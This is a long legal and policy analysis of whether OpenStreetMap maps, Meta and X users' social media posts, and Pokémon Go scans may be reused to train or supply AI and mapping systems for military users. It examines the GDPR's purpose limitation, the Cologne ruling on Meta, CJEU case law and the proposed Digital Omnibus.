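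A practical reason for the rule is that open projects combine material from many sources, and a map made from ten datasets with ten lists of forbidden uses would be very hard to use lawfully. Under the rule, a project that bans military use cannot call its data open in this sense, and it probably also has to give up some of the data it could otherwise combine with its own.

### How the US mapping agency merges maps

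In June 2015 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the satellite imagery company DigitalGlobe, now part of Vantor, released a tool called Hootenanny. They presented it as a way to use crowdsourced mapping, and the announcement mentioned OpenStreetMap's 2.5 million volunteers, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA and DigitalGlobe release open source toolkit*.

Hootenanny merges two maps of the same area. Canavosio-Zuzelski, Surratt and colleagues (2015), in *Hootenanny*, explain the process:

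1. The software translates both maps into OSM's format, in which labels describe each road or building.
2. It compares positions, shapes and names to find features that appear on both maps.
3. It combines the matching features and adds those that only one map contains. A user might keep the road positions from an official map and take new roads from the other.
4. A person checks the doubtful matches.
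5. The software exports the result, if necessary in a format that military mapmakers use.

The developers used machine learning to build the matching software, but they do not say that they trained it on OSM. The tool's main use for OSM data is to add them to another map, so the agency receives the volunteers' work as data that are still recognisable.

The developers' demonstration used road data from Washington, D.C., and the US Census Bureau. *OpenStreetMap a valuable tool in the GIS toolkit* (2016), from the Ohio regional planning body OVRDC, describes a more military example. At an OSM conference, DigitalGlobe and the NGA showed how the tool could enrich data from the Multinational Geospatial Co-production Program, through which allied armed forces share the work of mapping. None of these accounts describes a particular operation that relied on the merged maps.

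The evidence that armed forces use OpenStreetMap in combat is weaker. One mapper wrote on OpenStreetMap's website that they use the map "in actual war zones". The discussion began with an image of OpenStreetMap on the display of the Skyranger 35, an air-defence gun, but the same mapper pointed out that the image came from an advertisement.

### The volunteers' argument about military use

In February 2010 Martin Koppenhoefer, an OpenStreetMap volunteer, proposed a clause that would prohibit military and intelligence services from using the data. He did not expect it to stop them but thought the statement was worth making.

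Most of the replies opposed him. In *Use of OSM data by the military and/or intelligence services*, Bennett (2010) wrote "Free means free" and feared that the project would turn into a pressure group. He also asked where military use begins, and whether a ban would cover a private contractor, a soldier who edits the map in their spare time, or troops helping after an earthquake. Sánchez Ortega (2010) cited the Debian guidelines and argued that data closed to the military were not free.

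Emilie Laffray doubted that volunteers could win a lawsuit against an army, which would plead the national interest. Jeffrey Johnson pointed out that US military and intelligence services were already using the map. Chapman (2010) added that they gave data back once it was declassified. He also warned that a ban might lead to further bans, perhaps against religious groups or certain types of company.

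The objection about enforcement is the most convincing, since an army can use a map in secret. Still, a ban could have had some effect on contractors, who must show customers and auditors that they hold the rights to what they sell. Bennett's difficult cases are less of an obstacle, because "commercial use" is also hard to define and millions of Flickr users still choose licences that forbid it. Chapman's comparison with religious groups is weak, because a rule about how people use data need not discriminate by belief.

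Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the question more urgent. In April 2022 Tomas Straupis wrote in *Tactical mapping in Ukraine?*, another discussion on the project's mailing list, that OSM was much better than the paper maps captured from Russian commanders. Koppenhoefer, who had proposed the ban twelve years earlier, now saw no point in trying to withdraw the map. He replied that even if volunteers deleted the whole country from OSM, anyone could download the previous week's data.

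### Does "any purpose" amount to valid consent?

An OpenStreetMap contributor who has read the terms comes closer to giving valid blanket consent than anyone who scanned a statue for Niantic or photographed a mosque for Premise. The project told contributors that the data could be used in any field, not only for games or market research, and they could discuss military use openly before deciding whether to take part.

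Under European data protection law, this would still not count as consent because, like Premise's terms, it lacks a specific purpose. But the law rarely requires consent for this kind of data, because an army that downloads the outline of a road is not using the mapper's personal data. The editing history, however, records which account changed which place and when, and a long series of edits around one street may reveal where a volunteer lives. Permission to reuse the map is not consent to use that history for surveillance.

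OpenStreetMap's contributor agreement seems sound as an ordinary permission to use one's own work, provided the contributor understood it, but some probably did not. Volunteers mapped Nepal after the 2015 earthquake to help relief workers, and someone who joined for that reason may have accepted the terms without thinking about military use. The project could mention military use in plain words when people sign up, without restricting the licence.

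A volunteer abroad can trace a village from satellite images and license the result without the villagers' consent, though they may be the ones in danger if an army uses it. One participant in the Ukraine discussion asked whether the project should respect local mappers' right to decide what goes on the map. Local mappers would have to decide before anyone published the data, because the licence lets every later user keep a copy.

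## Social media posts in general-purpose models supplied to defence: Meta

Meta trains general-purpose AI models on public posts from its social networks, Facebook and Instagram. OpenStreetMap tells its volunteers that anyone may use their map for any purpose, but people who post publicly on Meta's networks have usually not decided to allow such open-ended use. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of language models, to US national security agencies and their contractors. Some Llama models also process images, and outsiders can download the trained parameters.

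Under this arrangement, Meta supplies a model but keeps the training data. An intelligence agency that uses Llama to sort posts it collected itself is carrying out surveillance, whether or not those posts helped train the model.

### Which Llama models learned from posts

The evidence is clearest for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Its model card, the developer's description of the model, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data, along with people's interactions with Meta's AI assistant. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes this description, and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* repeats it. The description does not give the share of the data that came from posts.

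Much less is clear about the versions that existed in November 2024. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had told Reuters that the training data for the company's new AI assistants included public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to Tech Newsday. The assistants were built on Llama, but a developer can train an assistant on extra data that was not used to train the downloadable model. Clegg's remark therefore does not establish that the Llama models first offered to defence users were trained on posts.

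Meta began training on Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025, after it had released Llama 4, so those posts should not have been in the original version's training data. Meta has continued to use social media posts since then, and lists them in its summary of the training data for Muse Spark, a newer model (Meta, 2026).

An American's public post could therefore have helped to train Llama 4. Connecting that post to military use would still require evidence that a defence user ran Llama 4 or a later model trained on posts. The 2024 announcement predates Llama 4, so it cannot provide that evidence.

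### The exception to Llama's use policy

Mobile World Live reported that Meta's acceptable use policy, which all Llama users must follow, prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to this ban for US agencies and contractors working on national security, according to Deccan Herald. Meta told Mobile World Live that it was also giving access to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

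Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that 14 named companies would bring Llama to government, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the defence technology firms Anduril and Palantir, and the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft. Some of the work was close to ordinary office use. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyse data. Scale AI's work was more clearly military, since it was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

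Meta's ban applied to people who used the model. Meta had not promised the people whose posts it used that their words would stay out of military systems, and it could grant the exception without asking them. Still, anyone who read the policy before November 2024 would reasonably have concluded that Meta did not want Llama used in war.

### Why Meta offers Europeans an opt-out

Meta relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on Europeans' posts, so it lets users object instead of asking for their consent. This allows it to use the posts of people who do nothing, which it would have to leave out if it needed consent.

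Consent would also be a poor fit for a general-purpose model, because Meta cannot list in advance everything people will do with Llama and may have no way to ask people who appear in someone else's posts.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must show that its interest is genuine and lawful and that it needs the personal data to pursue it. It must also weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that AI developers could use this ground if they met those conditions. The European Commission has since proposed to recognise the ground explicitly for some AI work, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026).

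Meta had first planned to start training in June 2024. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked for a delay. Meta announced a revised plan in April 2025, limited to adults' public content and their interactions with its AI. It told users by email and in its apps, and gave them about six weeks to object before training began.

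Meta's objection form covers all of its generative AI models. Users cannot allow training for a holiday-planning assistant but refuse it for a model that Lockheed Martin will use. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reproduces the accompanying notice as it stood in September 2025. In it, Meta told users that many of the models were available to "researchers, developers and others in the community" but did not mention defence, although it had announced the exception for defence ten months earlier.

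### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025 the consumer advice organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. It made three main arguments:

- Meta had not shown that it needed the posts. It could use anonymised or artificial data, or only people's conversations with its AI.
- The posts would include sensitive information, such as details of people's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly.
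- Putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services.

The court rejected the application on 23 May. Because the case was urgent, it made only a summary assessment and asked whether Meta's factual claims were more likely true than not. It considered only public posts because the organisation's application did not cover conversations with the AI.

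The court held that, under the Digital Markets Act, a company combines data only when it links one person's records across services, which Meta was not doing. It also accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant that could chat, help with planning and writing, and reflect regional customs. It saw no equally effective alternative to using the posts.

Weighing Meta's interests against those of users was harder. The court found that people who posted after 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first announced, should have expected AI training. It did not think people who had posted earlier could have expected it, even if they knew that Meta used data to improve its products. The court acknowledged several other problems, but none changed the result.

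| Problem the court acknowledged | Why it still allowed the training |
|---|---|
| Users could not have expected training on posts from before 26 June 2024 | They could object or make the posts private |
| People who appear in someone else's post cannot object for themselves | Meta removed some identifying details, and a detail that appears only once is unlikely to resurface |
| Meta cannot easily remove data from a trained model | It said it would leave the data out of later training, so their influence would fade |
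| Posts contain sensitive information about third parties | The stricter rule would apply only once the person asked for removal |

The last answer is the most legally doubtful. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges were not entirely sure of it. They left open whether to refer the point to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full hearing.

The court did not consider military use when it weighed the competing interests. Meta had cited its interest in a consumer assistant, and the court assessed only the effects of the training itself. It considered harm from later uses of the model too hard to foresee and said that people could pursue it separately. That approach is reasonable for unknown misuse of a chatbot but less convincing for defence use, which Meta had announced six months earlier. The consumer organisation had not based its case on purpose limitation either,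 so the ruling gives little guidance on whether people's posts may be used to train a military system.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, saw a fundamental difference between using people's data to improve a service they already use and using them to develop a separate model that is available to everyone. Users have much less reason to expect the second use, which produces the kind of model that can go to a defence contractor.

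Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Freshfields (2025) called it convincing. Pesch, who teaches data protection law, argues that the judges gave too much weight to a one-page press release, which the DPC had issued the night before the hearing and which contained no legal reasoning. She also says that written statements by a Meta manager, which the court treated as formal declarations, did not meet the legal requirements for such declarations. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the consumer organisation's side.

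The Hamburg commissioner had told the court that he would take urgent action against Meta, but after the ruling he dropped the plan to support a consistent European position. In August 2025 another German court dismissed a similar application by a Dutch foundation because it found that the matter was not urgent, so it did not assess the Cologne court's reasoning.

### Grok and the Irish regulator

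The DPC was stricter with X (formerly Twitter), whose public posts help train the Grok models made by its sister company xAI. In 2024 the DPC went to court in Ireland to stop X from using Europeans' posts for training. It ended the case within weeks, after X promised to limit the practice permanently.

Accounts of that promise differ. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says that X agreed never to train Grok on EU users' data and deleted what it had already used. But the Swiss data protection regulator, the FDPIC, found that X used Swiss users' posts unless they opted out, and noted that X offered the same opt-out in the EU. An opt-out would serve little purpose if X had stopped using EU posts. The FDPIC accepted the opt-out as sufficient under Swiss law.

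In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) announced a formal inquiry into whether X had used Europeans' public posts lawfully and transparently to train Grok. The DPC can fine X up to 4 per cent of its global revenue, but had apparently not published a decision by early December 2026. A second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images made with Grok and will not decide whether the training was lawful.

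The DPC has also turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users and may see other people's information while doing so. In November 2026, X stopped training models on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, after the DPC asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December, the regulator said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been discussing agents and model training with several global technology companies.

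Users in the United States have less protection. Tech Times reported in *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) that in June 2026 Grok was still training on their posts by default, and X was asking the FTC to end a 2022 privacy order that it said obstructed its AI work.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI, which makes Grok, a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A contractor can download and adapt Llama without such a contract with Meta. The connection between posts and defence is somewhat stronger for Grok, because xAI uses posts on X to train the same family of models that it sells to the Pentagon. It is still unclear whether any European's posts influenced the versions supplied, and the DPC's inquiry concerns how the models were trained rather than who bought them.

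### Does a tiny contribution give anyone a say?

One person's posts make almost no difference to a model like Llama. Suppose that V(D) measures how well a model performs after training on the dataset D, and that Pᵢ stands for the posts of one person. That person's contribution is

V(D) − V(D without Pᵢ)

which will usually be too small to measure. If one Cologne resident's remarks about carnival are missing, thousands of others will teach the model much the same thing. On this view, the person has no better claim to control Llama's uses than a language teacher has to decide whether a former pupil may join the army. What the model learned from them was general, and it serves hospitals as well as armed forces. If everyone who had contributed could veto a use, nobody could build such a model at all.

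But as with the Pokémon Go scans, the contribution of all the posts together, V(D) − V(D without any posts), could still be large. Meta's case in Cologne depended on that contribution being large. It argued that it needed Europeans' posts to adapt its AI to regional customs, and the court thought it at least more likely than not that Meta could not do so without them. After making that argument, Meta cannot easily dismiss the posts as negligible when users object to where the model goes.

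Khlaaf and colleagues argue more broadly that pooled data matters because the basic methods behind today's models are decades old and AI systems differ in the data they learn from. They suggest that governments may need to keep both military systems and personal data separate from commercial foundation models.

Their argument does not show how much social media posts contribute to Llama's performance on military tasks. Meta also trains Llama on other public and licensed data, and contractors such as Scale AI train it further for military use. Instagram posts probably contribute very little to a model's ability to summarise aircraft manuals. Posts might matter more for understanding slang or regional languages in intelligence work, but Meta has not published a comparison of Llama's performance on such tasks with and without posts in its training data.

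The small size of each contribution is a good argument against giving every user a veto, but not against telling users about military customers or letting them refuse. Someone can object to taking part in a military project even if they don't think it depends on them. Meta already lets Europeans withhold their posts without giving a reason, so it could easily mention defence users in the notice about that option. An objection stops only future training, so it doesn't affect models Meta has already released. A contractor that has downloaded Llama 4 can go on using its copy.

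## The GDPR's purpose limitation, its enforcement and the defence exemption

The Cologne ruling concerned Meta's legal ground for training on people's posts, not purpose limitation. These are separate requirements under the GDPR, so an organisation with a legal ground for holding personal data can still break the law by using the data for another purpose.

### The rule and its five factors

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to specify their purposes when they collect personal data, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can be different without being incompatible. To tell which it is, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider, among other things:

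1. any link between the original purpose and the new one
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, in particular whether they reveal sensitive matters such as health, religion or criminal convictions
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

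The article does not say how much weight to give each factor, and other factors can also be considered. Recital 50, an explanatory passage accompanying the regulation, adds that people's reasonable expectations matter. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) study how purpose limitation applies to machine learning and describe the conditions for changing a purpose as narrow.

A controller can skip the test if people consent to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law authorises the change and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including national security and defence. A parliament could therefore pass a law that obliges companies to give the army data they had collected for a game. Courts have already dealt with such changes of purpose in civilian cases. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a Swedish case in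 which one side in a civil lawsuit wanted a staff register that a company had kept for tax inspections.

Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. That exception is now central to a political dispute about AI.

### When the original ground was consent

Article 6(4) does not state whether a company may use the five factors to extend a consent it already has. A company could argue that it may, because the article does not exclude data collected with consent and recital 50 requires no separate legal ground for a compatible use. But if people consented to the use of their data to improve games, their consent covers only that purpose.

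The EDPB takes the opposite view, as its example of the television network shows. If a company could extend consent to every purpose it considered compatible, people would in effect be agreeing to the original purpose and any other the company judged similar. Asking for consent again also lets people refuse the new purpose, which the compatibility test does not.

The disagreement matters most for purposes that fall between minor changes and remote uses, for example if Niantic had wanted to use its scans in a tourist guide. It has little practical effect on minor changes, since repairing a feature that players consented to is arguably part of the original purpose. It also has little effect on remote uses, because a use that players would never have expected is likely to fail the test anyway.

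Asking users for consent again may be difficult, because Scopely now runs Pokémon Go and many people who scanned a statue in 2021 have stopped playing. A company that has lost touch with its users must still get any consent the GDPR requires.

### Digi's forgotten test database

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how the test works in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in April 2018. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" accessed data about some 322,000 people and sent Digi one line of it as proof. Hungary's data protection authority fined the company 100 million forints, or about €248,000.

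The CJEU held that any use after the initial collection counts as further processing, but that compatibility needs to be assessed only if the purpose has changed. The five factors for assessing it reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and ensure that the new use stays within people's legitimate expectations. Digi's customers had given their data to get a subscription, and errors in the database could disrupt that service. The court therefore saw a specific link between the subscriptions and the tests, though it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

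A separate rule, storage limitation, required Digi to delete the copied data once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors. The court considered it irrelevant that the company had forgotten to do so.

*Digi* would help Niantic defend using a scan to test or repair the game's AR features. It would not help much with a navigation system for another company's military customers, because that system does nothing for the service the player signed up for. The ruling also does not settle how far a company can extend consent, because Digi had collected its data under contracts. Under the storage rule, Niantic Spatial also needs a current purpose for keeping the old scans if they are still personal data, and the chance that they might one day be useful is unlikely to be enough.

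### Schrems v Meta

Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, accepted new Facebook terms in 2018. He then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay people, as SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024) recounts. He had also mentioned his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion, and one question for the CJEU was whether that statement allowed Meta to use other information about his sexual orientation.

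The court decided that the statement did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained outside the platform, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024). It also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. The court called indefinite storage for that purpose a "disproportionate interference" with users' rights, in a passage quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

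The official notice, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), lists purpose limitation among the subjects of the case, but the court's answers rest on other rules. One is data minimisation, which allows organisations to use only the data they need for a purpose. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that this rule applies even when users have consented to personalised advertising. Valid consent therefore doesn't entitle a company to use all the data it has collected.

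Schrems's lawyer, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig, told Fortune (2024) that only a small part of Meta's data pool would remain available for advertising. The Austrian courts were left to decide how small. It is also unclear how far the ruling limits AI training. Seven months after the ruling, the Cologne court let Meta train on public posts of any age.

### Regulators' decisions on changed purposes and vague consent

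One of the clearest decisions about reusing data for a new purpose involved a Belgian mayor. Residents had emailed him, through their architect, about a building plot. The day before the local elections in October 2018, he used their email addresses to send them campaign messages. Belgium's data protection authority fined him €2,000 in 2019, although the addresses were neither secret nor sensitive and the harm was slight. People who write to a town hall about a planning matter do not expect to receive election material.

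Consent was the central issue in Norway's Grindr case. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, passed users' locations, advertising identifiers and other details to advertising companies. To use the app, people had to accept the whole privacy policy when they registered. Grindr did not ask them separately about sharing their data for advertising.

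The Norwegian authority decided that this consent was not free, specific or informed, and in December 2021 it fined Grindr 65 million kroner, then about €6.5 million. It also held that using Grindr is itself sensitive information, because it indicates a person's sexual orientation. The authority did not have to show that anyone had misused the data. An appeals board upheld the fine in 2023, as did the Oslo District Court in 2024. As in the X-Mode case, app users had agreed to one thing while their locations went to companies they knew nothing about.

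Italy's case against OpenAI dealt more directly with AI training. In November 2024 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had processed personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The fine also covered an unreported data breach and a lack of age checks.

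A court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026. It found that the Garante had lost its power to decide the case in February 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base and so became its lead regulator. PPC Land reports that the court's full reasoning, published in May, does not examine the substance of the decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, had described the judgment as overturning the substance. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training. That question now falls to the Irish regulator, and it is unclear whether the regulator will pursue it.

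Only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to PPC Land, which cites the EDPB. It also cites noyb's estimate that Ireland had collected 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though many of those fines are under appeal. A company that reuses old scans therefore runs only a small risk of paying a fine, even if the reuse is unlawful.

None of these decisions concerned data or models that went to armed forces. Nor did the fines against Clearview, which were for collecting images of people's faces. A CJEU case about intelligence agencies comes closer.

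### Where EU law stops

National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, so Article 2(2) of the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. Recital 16 gives national security as the example. The article also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy, such as joint military missions. In a 2021 ruling about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the CJEU limited the first exclusion to what state authorities do to safeguard national security and activities of the same kind.

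A company that sells data to an army is not a state authority. The CJEU dealt with a similar situation in *Privacy International* (C-623/17), decided in October 2020. British law allowed ministers to order phone and internet companies to hand over records in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice, and the British government argued that it concerned national security and so fell outside EU law.

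The court rejected this argument. A company that hands over records is processing personal data, so the transfer falls under EU law even if an intelligence agency ordered it and will be the only user. The court also held that EU law forbids governments from requiring such transfers of everyone's data indiscriminately. But if an agency intercepts communications itself and places no obligation on a company, only national law and human rights law apply, not the directive.

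The ruling's reasoning probably extends to game developers and data brokers, even though it interpreted the ePrivacy Directive, which governs phone and internet providers, and not the GDPR. The court noted that the GDPR distinguishes similarly between the state's own activities and those of private parties. A company that sells data by choice would have an even weaker argument for being treated differently, since it cannot say that a government compelled it to.

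The European position on purchased data is therefore quite different from that of the US government, which maintains that its agencies can buy such records freely. In the EU, a broker needs a legal ground to sell personal data to an intelligence agency, and the sale must be compatible with the purpose for which the broker obtained the data. National law largely governs what the agency does with the data afterwards.

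The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. If a military navigation system also guides delivery robots, its use is not exclusively military, and the Act still applies to the civilian use. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a contractor exempt from the Act may still have to comply with the GDPR.

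| Activity | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company gives personal data to an EU country's armed forces | Applies to the company | Not relevant if no AI system is involved |
| A company trains a military navigation system on personal data, for its own business | Applies to the company | Does not apply if the system is exclusively military |
| A company supplies a trained model without the data | Applies to the supply only if the model itself contains personal data | Does not apply if the system is exclusively military |
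| An EU army searches records for intelligence | Does not apply to the army's national security work | Does not apply to AI used exclusively for that work |

A European company that sends personal data to the United States must follow the GDPR's rules on international transfers, but European regulators have no practical way to supervise what the US Army does with the data.

### A 2021 scan and a 2026 drone

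Suppose a player in the EU scanned a place for Pokémon Go in 2021, and Niantic Spatial uses the recording in 2026 to train a navigation model for drones. No source traces an individual scan from the game to such a model. The GDPR applied to Niantic in 2021 because the company offered its game to people in the EU. It is less certain whether the GDPR still covers training by a US company that no longer runs the game, but the example assumes that it does.

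The GDPR's purpose limitation applies only if the recording is personal data. A player's scan of a statue is personal data only while details such as an account name and a time link it to the player.

A passer-by in the background is identifiable by their face, and perhaps by a number plate or unusual clothes. Niantic promised to blur such details, but a blurred face beside a legible name badge would still be personal data.

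Scans of living rooms are the hardest to anonymise. They may show family photographs, letters or a religious picture, and even when the room is empty, the scan's coordinates give an address that anyone can use to find out who lives there. The company cannot remove the coordinates without losing much of the scan's value, because a positioning system requires the exact location of each image. Floris De Hingh's scan of his flat could therefore remain personal data even without his account name.

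Where the recording is still personal data, Niantic Spatial would have to consider the five factors.

The link between Niantic's original use of scans and drone navigation is technical and has little to do with purpose. Niantic said in 2021 that it would use scans to build a three-dimensional understanding of real places so that it could offer its users new AR experiences. A drone navigation model does something technically similar, which is the company's best argument, but a drone that finds its way when satellite signals fail does not offer those users new AR experiences.

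The context in which Niantic collected the recordings counts heavily against the new use. Players were dealing with a games company and gave it the recordings to earn rewards. Niantic listed scanning among the things it would do only with consent. Even players who guessed that it was making maps had little reason to expect a defence product five years later.

**Nature of the data.** A scan of a statue linked to an account name is fairly harmless, although a series of such scans could show where someone spends their time. A scan of a home is much more private, and a religious picture on the wall may reveal religious beliefs, which the GDPR specially protects. This factor is close to neutral for the statue scan and clearly weighs against reuse of the home scan.

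**Consequences.** Training on one recording is unlikely to put the player at risk. The drone may harm somebody else, but Article 6(4) refers to consequences for the people whose data the company uses. The player might still be distressed to have helped build a military system. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, written under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators counted distress at losing control of one's data as a relevant consequence. They did not discuss moral objections to the end product. On balance, this factor slightly favours the company.

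Blurring faces, recording no sound and keeping the scans from the defence partner are safeguards that count in Niantic Spatial's favour. They protect players' privacy, but they do not bring the new purpose closer to the original one.

The new use would probably fail the test, mainly because it lacks a close link to the original purpose and people would not have expected it. Strong safeguards can compensate for some risk, but *Digi* treats these two factors as central. Because the original ground was consent, the EDPB would expect Niantic Spatial to ask for consent again in any case. The company could instead try to rely on legitimate interests, as Meta did in Cologne. But Meta had told its users about the training beforehand and given them a way to object, and former Pokémon Go players have been offered neither.

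The result depends on what the company does. If it sold the recording itself to a defence contractor, the link between purposes and the context of collection would be just as weak, and the consequences would be worse because another organisation would hold the data. If an intelligence agency wanted the scans to trace the player's movements, the possible harm to the player would become the most serious factor. If Niantic had trained a model in 2022 to improve its games, then adapted it for drones in 2026 without using the recording again, there might be no new use of the player's data to test.

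### The Digital Omnibus: reuse for research

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It would change the research exception and the rules on AI training.

Article 5 currently treats reuse for research as "not incompatible" with the original purpose. The Commission wants to state that such reuse is compatible regardless of the five factors. It would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). The definition includes technological development and demonstration. Research must aim at the "growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing" and meet ethical standards, but it may also serve a commercial interest.

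A published study comparing drone navigation with and without game scans might meet this definition. Training a secret product for sale would fit less easily, since it adds little to general knowledge. But a company could argue that it was applying existing knowledge in a new way, which also falls under the definition. If regulators agreed, the company would not have to show any link between the game and the drone, although it would still need a legal ground and the safeguards required for research.

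The member states' first draft was more cautious. The Council of the EU, which represents their governments, proposed in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) that regulators should judge research by its objective characteristics and not simply accept a company's description of it. The draft also said that research should serve the public interest and respect the idea of consent to take part. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Commission's definition.

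The European Parliament is divided over how to define research. Its two lead negotiators left the definition largely unchanged in their joint draft in June, then proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, would follow the OECD's definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would confine research to independent work in the public interest and drop the sentence about commercial interests. Some other amendments would state that training an AI system can count as research, while others would rule that out.

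Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers and libraries, argues that a definition would spare them from waiting for regulators and courts to draw the boundary case by case. Those who would delete the definition fear that it will become a way to lighten companies' obligations. Both concerns are reasonable. Kaljurand's version would keep a definition and address much of the second concern, but it would exclude some company research whose results might benefit the public.

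### The Digital Omnibus: AI training

The Commission also proposed an article, 88c, to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. In April Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had rejected it. In June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports reform, complained that most of what was left of the Commission's changes had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. But when the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, the date given in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the article was back as 88bis.

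The text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. They would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, apply safeguards and respect the right to object. Sensitive data could be present in a training set only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was not technically possible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

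The text is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that Germany supported it, though this may refer only to the AI article. Rudl attributes Germany's objections to other matters, such as the rules on cookies.

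Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, argues that uncertainty over the legal ground has held back European AI. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project. The report points out that users often benefit from training too, such as when a model learns smaller languages or becomes less biased. It also criticises the Commission's draft for vague terms and for leaving room for countries to bring back a consent requirement. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the wider package would cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive, White reported.

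The annulled OpenAI fine supports the argument about uncertainty, because more than three years after the Garante first acted against ChatGPT, no court had ruled on whether its training was lawful. But developers do have some guidance. The Cologne court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis in 2025, and the EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), explains how private companies can rely on that basis and states that purpose limitation applies.

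noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the text would presume companies' interests to be overriding whenever they use data "in the context of AI", even data that people entered decades ago or that concern people who were never the company's customers. Schrems told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game". noyb also points out that the safeguards the Council added mostly repeat duties that companies already have.

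The last point is convincing, but noyb goes too far in saying that training would automatically be lawful. On Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to carry out the balancing test, and a court could find against them. The right to object is the greater weakness, because it is of little use to people who do not know that a company still has their data.

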